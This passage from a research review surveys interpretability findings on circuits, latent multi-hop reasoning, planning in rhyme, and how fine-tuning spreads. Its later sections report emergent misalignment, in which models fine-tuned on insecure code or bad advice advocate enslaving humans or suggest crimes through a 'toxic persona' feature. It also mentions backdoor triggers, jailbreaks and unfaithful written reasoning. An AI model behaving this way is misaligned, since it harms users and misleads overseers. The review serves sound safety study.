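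This is evidence that Gemma-2-2B lacks a uniform method, but the circuits are weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups belonged to one family, so whether the model has one circuit or five depends on the threshold. The scores are also for connections between whole components, and Li and Subramani found that such connections are poor at isolating a task.

In the second study, Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, evaluated logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and "true" or "false", adding brackets doesn't change its value. Yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. Brackets can change the value of expressions that also contain "and". For these, the circuits differed again, but accuracy was stable. Sun concludes that whether circuit stability is desirable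 depends on the task. The circuits differed both when the model failed and when it succeeded, so someone who didn't know the rules of logic could not have used the difference to predict either result.

In the third study, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sport were plausible, such as a footballer scoring a touchdown. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and circuit stability. Sun split the statements into five groups at random, so stability here measures how consistent the circuit is across similar samples. Longer answers also provide more tokens to average over, which could make the scores steadier even if the model's method doesn't change.

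Sun did not compare stability with confidence. For addition, this would be easy to do by checking whether the model's entropy also rises when the second number is longer than the first. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether measuring 64 circuits predicts anything that the model's output doesn't already show.

### Tests on other tasks

Overlap was a weaker guide in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which tested whether the circuit from one variant of a task could reproduce the model's behaviour on another variant that differed, for example, in syntax. Among 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 when only one did and 0.54 when both did, so overlap alone could not reliably distinguish these cases. The experiment tests whether a circuit transfers rather than whether the model answers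 correctly, but it suggests that de Varda and colleagues' result may not hold for every task or kind of circuit.

Some of the strongest correlations come from image classifiers. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 of them that had to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, after training on three other styles. For each model, they compared the circuits for each class across the training styles and calculated

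alignment = (average similarity within a class) − (average similarity between classes)

A model scores well if, for example, its dog circuit is much the same for photographs and cartoons but different from its horse circuit. Ranking models by this score correlated at 0.88 with ranking them by accuracy on the new style. The correlation was 0.73 when models were ranked by accuracy on held-back images in the familiar styles, and 0.66 when they were ranked by entropy on images in the new style. The score also ranked models well when they shared a design or a training method, so it doesn't merely distinguish good methods from bad ones. However, it can't identify which images a particular model will get wrong. These models classify images and don't generate text, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

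Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, predicted errors in single steps of written reasoning. They built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote, and trained a classifier on summary statistics such as the number of active features and the density of connections. The steps came from logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong steps:

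| Steps tested | Best confidence measure | Classifier trained on the same task | Best classifier trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 |

The classifiers beat confidence on the tasks they were trained on, but mostly did worse than it on others. Errors in arithmetic apparently produce different patterns in the graph from errors in word problems, even though word problems also involve arithmetic. The comparison with confidence is not quite fair, because the classifier's inputs include the probability and entropy of the model's output. However, removing these and the other overall statistics lowered the AUC for arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.896, so most of the advantage came from elsewhere in the graph. The classifier would be of little practical use on word problems,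 because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the graph could show the cause of an error. When solving 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions are better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, but they cover only two chosen examples, and the researchers don't present them as a general way to repair a model's reasoning.

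## Do the pathways extend to tasks with many steps?

A model can compute the intermediate results of a task with several steps inside one pass through its layers, as Haiku did with Texas in the Dallas example, or it can write them out and use what it has written. Most tracing methods explain a single pass, so they reveal more about a longer task when the model works out more of it before writing anything.

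### Combining two facts in one pass

Researchers usually test this with two-hop questions, which require two facts joined by a "bridge". For "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the bridge is John Lennon. Models can often recall both facts but still get the question wrong when they must answer immediately.

Early work in 2024 found substantial evidence that models identify the bridge, but only moderate evidence that they then use it to find the second fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes two further results from that year. Biran and colleagues found that even when a model identifies the bridge correctly, its later layers often don't use it. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers until they grokked two-hop questions, but the resulting circuits failed on out-of-distribution examples.

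Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because a model may have read about *Imagine* and Yoko Ono in the same text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, memorised answers explain much of models' success on two-hop questions, but not all of it.

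Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked two-hop questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

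The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The researchers could measure the probability that two of the models gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other test answers, so these two models hadn't made even partial progress towards combining the facts.

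The order of the layers could explain such a failure. Suppose a model looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time "Hay" is available, layer 10 has already run, and the pass can't go back to it. The model then can't look up the birthplace in that pass, even though it stores both facts.

This can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only its early layers on the spouses and only later ones on the birthplaces, but the model still couldn't combine the facts. Training layer 10 to represent the bridge didn't help either, because the model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

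Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge is in the wrong form for the second lookup. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as a word to output. To look up Hay's birthplace, it needs a representation of Hay that works as an input. If the two representations differ, later layers may be unable to use the bridge even when earlier layers retrieve it soon enough.

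Models did better in three easier settings, which the researchers tested with Llama 3 8B:

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both new, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both new, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both new, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First new, second from the original training | About 20% |

The same-document result is weak evidence of two-step inference, because Russ and Showing occur in the same text and the model can link them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to find them there, so it doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

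The last row is the best evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts. In one case, Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. It got over 99% of the new facts right and about 65% of the old ones. If it had combined them whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but its actual score was less than a third of that.

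*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests why the second fact matters so much. It reports that models generalise reliably when the second step stays within the training distribution and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. This fits the table, since the original training text probably used facts about Scala in many longer chains of thought, whereas no text had used Hay's birthplace in this way. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) makes a similar claim about the original training. To address the failure, the first paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly, so a bridge that appears in late layers could be used on the next round.

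Models may not take the steps in strict layer order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the assumption that they do and tests it on questions with two, three and four steps.

### Intermediate results that many computations can use

A model that finds a bridge could use it for only one purpose or make it available to many later computations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

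Their method, the Jacobian lens, extends the logit lens by estimating what the remaining layers would do to a vector before the output step:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

p = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ changes the final vectors at that position and later ones. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. U is again the matrix that gives each token a raw score, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. The method also gives each word a direction at every layer.

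To test whether an intermediate concept affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly two words' directions were present in the vector and swapped the two strengths, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6.

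On 50 two-hop prompts, such exchanges made the answer for the new concept the model's top prediction in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of the two larger models. Exchanging the concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model was using the animal to find the number.

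The main test of wider availability made the same swap in several prompts. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tested 16 functions of this kind, covering countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

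The result supports shared representations more strongly for some kinds of concept than for others. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere or represent them along directions that don't match the words. The result also doesn't show how the model uses a shared concept. It could have one narrow rule for capitals and another for languages, each taking "France" as input.

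A model can do several calculations in order within a single pass, without writing anything. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top item in the lens's list was 21, then 42 and finally 49 in later and later layers. Interventions confirmed that the model depended on these results at about the same depths.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the set of concepts that the lens can read to the "global workspace". In one theory from neuroscience, this workspace holds the small part of the brain's activity that many other processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning where to shop as an example of such activity in people, and contrasts it with controlling posture, which people do without noticing. The study takes no position on whether models have experiences.

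Much of what a model does seems to bypass this workspace. In a test with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, Sonnet 4.5 then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, so finding a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

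The workspace also seems small. About 25 word directions were typically active at once, and several of them can represent a single idea. That is enough for a question about a spider's legs, but a task with dozens of intermediate results might not fit. The lens may underestimate the capacity, because it detects only concepts that the model can express as a single token.

### Planning the end of a line

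In the tasks so far, the answer comes immediately after the prompt. Rhyming poetry tests whether a model works towards a word that it will write several tokens later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, where the model selects the rhyme first and writes a line that leads to it, from improvisation, where it writes word by word and selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

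Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

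The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the word in advance, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model plans by itself. In one poem, after a first line ending in "fall", activating "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The experiment shows that a word represented at the line break can shape a whole line, even if the model would not have chosen that word.

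In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation causes it both to write the word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

The simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", requires "an" rather than "a", so the model has to select the noun before writing the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made the models write "an" less often, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors.

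In couplets, the larger models planned the rhyme in advance but hardly adapted the earlier words to lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the two largest models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. To test whether the rest of the second line had also adapted, the researchers removed its last word and had the model complete it again while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after this line than after the line it had originally written.

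Attribution graphs suggested a simpler process, in which these models retrieved the sound of the first line's ending as they neared the end of the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes represent a specific word slightly in advance, for instance "night" before writing "in the night". Planning a short phrase is much easier than planning a whole line.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a rhyme word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin used a different method from Lindsey and colleagues to find features, and could have missed those that represent a plan, so he also replaced the model's entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem with a different rhyme.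 This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

That last test doesn't depend on finding the right features, but it leaves the previous line's final word in place. Hanna and Ameisen's account predicts that the test wouldn't affect a model that attends back to this word when it produces a rhyme. Jacopin interprets his result as limiting where the Haiku finding applies, not as refuting it.

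Two models of similar size also differ, so size can't be the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night", which is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model could plan the next rhyme. It isn't active after the second line, where there is nothing left to rhyme. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't single out the first line break. Such patterns are only suggestive. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between positions where a researcher can read the coming rhyme in the model's state and positions where changing that state changes the rhyme. Only the second kind shows that the model uses the information.

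A newer example of backward planning comes from Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of that second line, the lens already showed "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", "coming fight" became "morning light", which shows that the planned word also affected the word before it.

Evidence from rhyme may be misleading about planning in other tasks. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models have dedicated rhyme features because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. Its search found no equally clear groups of features for types in computer code or for cooking. Models might still plan in those areas, but this method couldn't detect it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning develops case by case, starting with common and simple ones, and that a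 model may be able to plan for "an accountant" but not for a couplet. This fits the narrow-rules view better than the view that models have a general ability to plan.

### From symptoms to the next question

Choosing a question to ask a patient is closer to the complex tasks people want models to do, because a doctor has to consider several possible illnesses and work out which question would help tell them apart. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

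The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. In the attribution graph, the pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause similar pain, were also active.

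When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia also switched off. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the original answer depended on an unstated diagnosis, and that the model could use a second diagnosis when the first was suppressed.

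This is weaker evidence that the model compared the two illnesses. A model could settle on the most likely illness and ask about another of its symptoms. That would often produce a good question, even if the model hadn't worked out which question best separates the possibilities. A better test would include a symptom typical of both illnesses and check whether the model avoids asking about it.

Lindsey and colleagues call the symptoms "textbook" and the diagnosis clear-cut, and they warn that this example doesn't justify trusting models' medical answers without an expert. They traced three further cases, the last of which was harder to interpret. In it, a man had worsening breathlessness, tiredness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and the breathlessness. Features for a sudden blockage of blood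 to the heart were also active, but received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Chest pain helps distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had chosen it for that reason. In general, they think the model uses many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

### What written reasoning adds

Writing out a step removes the main obstacles in the two-fact experiments. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the word "Hay" is part of the text and enters at the first layer on the next pass. It is therefore available before the model retrieves any stored fact, and in the form of an input. Balesni and colleagues use this to explain why the same models succeed with written steps and fail without them.

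Writing out steps also gives a model more computation. One pass has a fixed number of layers, but each new token starts another pass that can build on everything written so far. Researchers have proved that, by writing out steps, transformers can solve some problems that they can't solve in a single pass. It is unclear how much these proofs matter for current models, since a hundred or more layers may be enough for many practical questions. Balesni and colleagues note that written reasoning helps mostly with mathematical and symbolic problems.

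The workspace study gives more direct evidence that text can replace internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position in a range of Sonnet 4.5's layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K word problems, the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They interpret this as showing that a model has less to hold internally when it writes out its steps.

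The two-fact results may understate how well single passes work in practice. A model that reviews a contract or repairs a program has most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and in the Llama experiments, facts in the prompt were easier to combine than newly taught ones in separate documents. But such a task requires many decisions, and an error in one can affect all the later ones.

### Tracing thousands of tokens

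When a model writes out its reasoning, a graph for the final answer may explain very little. If the second-to-last line contains "= 49", the graph for the answer will probably show the model copying 49. To find out how the model got 49, a researcher needs a graph for that earlier token, then graphs for the numbers it depended on, and so on back to the question.

A full account of a 5,000-token solution would therefore take 5,000 graphs. Annotating them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Labelling them automatically with Patel and colleagues' method would cost $250 to $3,000 at the prices they reported for short prompts. Someone would still have to work out how the graphs fit together. Later tokens also have more text before them, so their graphs have more positions from which a feature could influence the answer.

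The graphs' known weaknesses also become more serious. The attention they leave unexplained matters more when it carries information between written steps, and errors can grow along longer pathways. A researcher could trace only the tokens that seem important, but would need a way to identify them before knowing how the model reached its answer.

The written text is an incomplete guide to how a model reaches its answer. Balesni and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's stated reasoning did not reliably reflect what caused its answer, and Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its graph either. An easier check would be to change a written step and see whether the conclusion changes. That would show whether the model relies on the step, but not how it produced it.

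Nuanced tasks may have no single token to trace. A recommendation to reject a contract might be spread over three paragraphs, with no single word containing the decision. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a direction in the model's activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing which features contributed to it. Researchers would first have to find such a direction and show that it affects the model's behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen write that little earlier work has traced features this way. They also note that few large open models have transcoders, and that the open models they studied are too weak at complex planning to be good test cases.

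## How does new training spread beyond what was taught?

Researchers can also study generalisation through fine-tuning, because they know which examples they added. They can look for changes in behaviour that those examples don't cover, and ask whether the changes come from existing features or new rules.

### From insecure code to bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call behaviour that conflicts with human values misaligned, and they call its spread from narrow training emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples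 on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the misalignment seen after fine-tuning on insecure code. That misalignment also largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The model may have learned to answer like someone who would hand over unsafe code without a warning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention a survey in which experts found the result highly unexpected.

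Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Wrong advice on any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

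The researchers saw the same effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

### Comparing features before and after training

To look for this, the OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and calculated for each feature i

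Δᵢ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

The researchers averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, and some respond to fiction.

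Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases the researchers limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. The increase in the feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the activation rose noticeably with only 5% bad examples, a level at which their tests detected no misaligned answers.

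"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who gives such advice, because this makes the fine-tuning answers more probable, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. Some of the reasoning models rewarded for bad answers in the study mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

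However, the toxic persona feature does not control every kind of bad behaviour. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Researchers fine-tuned the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code again, this time on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good advice in another subject apparently reduced the broader misalignment more than it reduced the tendency to write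 insecure code.

### A common direction in differently trained models

If fine-tuning strengthens existing features, different kinds of bad advice should change a model in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They calculated a direction from one misaligned model:

v = (average activation on misaligned answers) − (average activation on aligned answers)

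Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that adding v to the original model made it misaligned, and that ablating v made many differently trained models more aligned.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether emergently misaligned models use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original towards misalignment. Of 368 heads, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three models. Three random sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. The overlap expected by chance is probably higher than that, because all the top heads were in a few layers just before the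 point of measurement.

In each fine-tuned model, they then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. The test used only nine questions. Haseeb and Tahir also calculated all three directions from answers that the medical model wrote, which could have made the models look more alike.

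Nadaf looked for the common structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so it caused the difference in activations. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions in each of four subject areas. The average overlap between areas, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding this common structure to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

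This is good evidence that the model could already represent a reckless speaker across subjects. It doesn't show that the representation came from the original training text, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned. The SAE comparison uses a fixed list of features, so it can show which of them became more active but can't find a feature that the new fine-tuning created.

### Does a feature that controls the effect explain it?

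A feature that can cause or suppress misalignment may not be the reason a fine-tuned model is misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they chose about 30 features whose activation had changed and whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as those mentioning jailbreaks or manipulation. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered, while random features from the same lists almost never did. Steering the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

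This confirms that single features can control the effect, but other results suggest that they do not explain it. How much a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it caused misalignment. Some of the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently reduce it in the fine-tuned models. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered Gemma 2 9B's misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%, but a loss of politeness is unlikely to cause harmful advice. Strengthening the feature probably pushed the model back towards its usual style as an assistant, which would suppress misalignment whatever had caused it.

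Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment. Many of the top documents were about villains or domination. When they fine-tuned the models on each feature's top documents, 21 of 23 features became more active, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Cleaning up the documents and presenting them as answers to questions didn't cause coherent misalignment either. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

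So a rise in the right feature is not enough. One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning has to connect an existing character to the model's role as an assistant, which villain stories don't do. Unlike the web documents, the new questions and answers were also written by a language model, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

Nadaf tested whether misalignment depends on the reckless-speaker directions by removing them from the model's activations. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may not have learned anything that could spread. Removing the directions after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other parts of the model, or the later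 removal may have been a weaker intervention.

### How robust is the effect?

Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may have simpler causes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This may explain part of the effect in some models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes.

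The rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. They usually have another language model rate each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above some threshold. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers using different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence of a new persona, though the rates of 20% or more in many of the experiments are stronger evidence.

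*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark, reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently, and that a model with a low rate can still have changed a lot in particular behaviours. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that different features lead to different kinds of bad behaviour.

Two replications in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct only partly succeeded. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment by training the model on risky financial advice. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it, and further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's quick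 reversal, but it doesn't refute that result, because OpenAI used a different model and different data.

The second partial failure was in the security-course control. Nadaf found misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as educational. If anything, this is the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result, although a more sensitive measurement of the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction. The control is the main evidence that implied intent matters, so its failure in a smaller model is a real weakness.

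### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Suppose that fine-tuning on bad medical advice adds a "reckless" direction v to the model's activations:

h′ = h + c(x) · v

Here c(x) is the amount added for question x. To fit the training data, c(x) has to be about 1 for medical questions. In the broad solution, it is 1 for every question. In the narrow solution, it is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, so the model also has to make the change depend on the subject. The training data contain only medical questions, so both solutions fit them equally well, and making the change depend on the subject does not improve the fit.

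Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this preference in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They found that models can learn the narrow task alone but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. An earlier report on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained narrow models by adding a penalty:

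loss = (error on the bad medical advice) + β · (change in behaviour on other subjects)

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. Models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but did not answer general questions in a misaligned way, so the spread is not inevitable.

Another possible reason for the preference is that a model's weights can change in a direction that makes it reckless without affecting its other predictions, so nothing limits the change. Nadaf looked for such a "flat" direction among the weight changes that misaligned models share and found none. A measure of the model's error curved about seven times as strongly along these directions as along random ones.

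### Using facts that training only implied

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to use facts that its training data imply but never state, which is called out-of-context reasoning. For instance, researchers fine-tuned models on distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and known cities. Some of these models could then name the real city that "City 12345" stood for and answer other questions about it, although no training example identified it.

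In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this task and three others in Gemma 3 12B. In one, the model learned to predict the outputs of an unnamed function and then had to describe that function. In another, it learned to choose risky or safe options and then had to report its own attitude to risk. The third added a backdoor to the risk task, so that the model acted riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger.

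They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it:

output = Wx + BAx

The vector BAx that LoRA adds can point in different directions for different inputs. With this study's settings, it could combine up to 64 independent directions. The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer and compared BAx across 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For every task they checked except the backdoor, almost all of these vectors lay along the same line, so the fine-tuning had come close to adding one constant direction.

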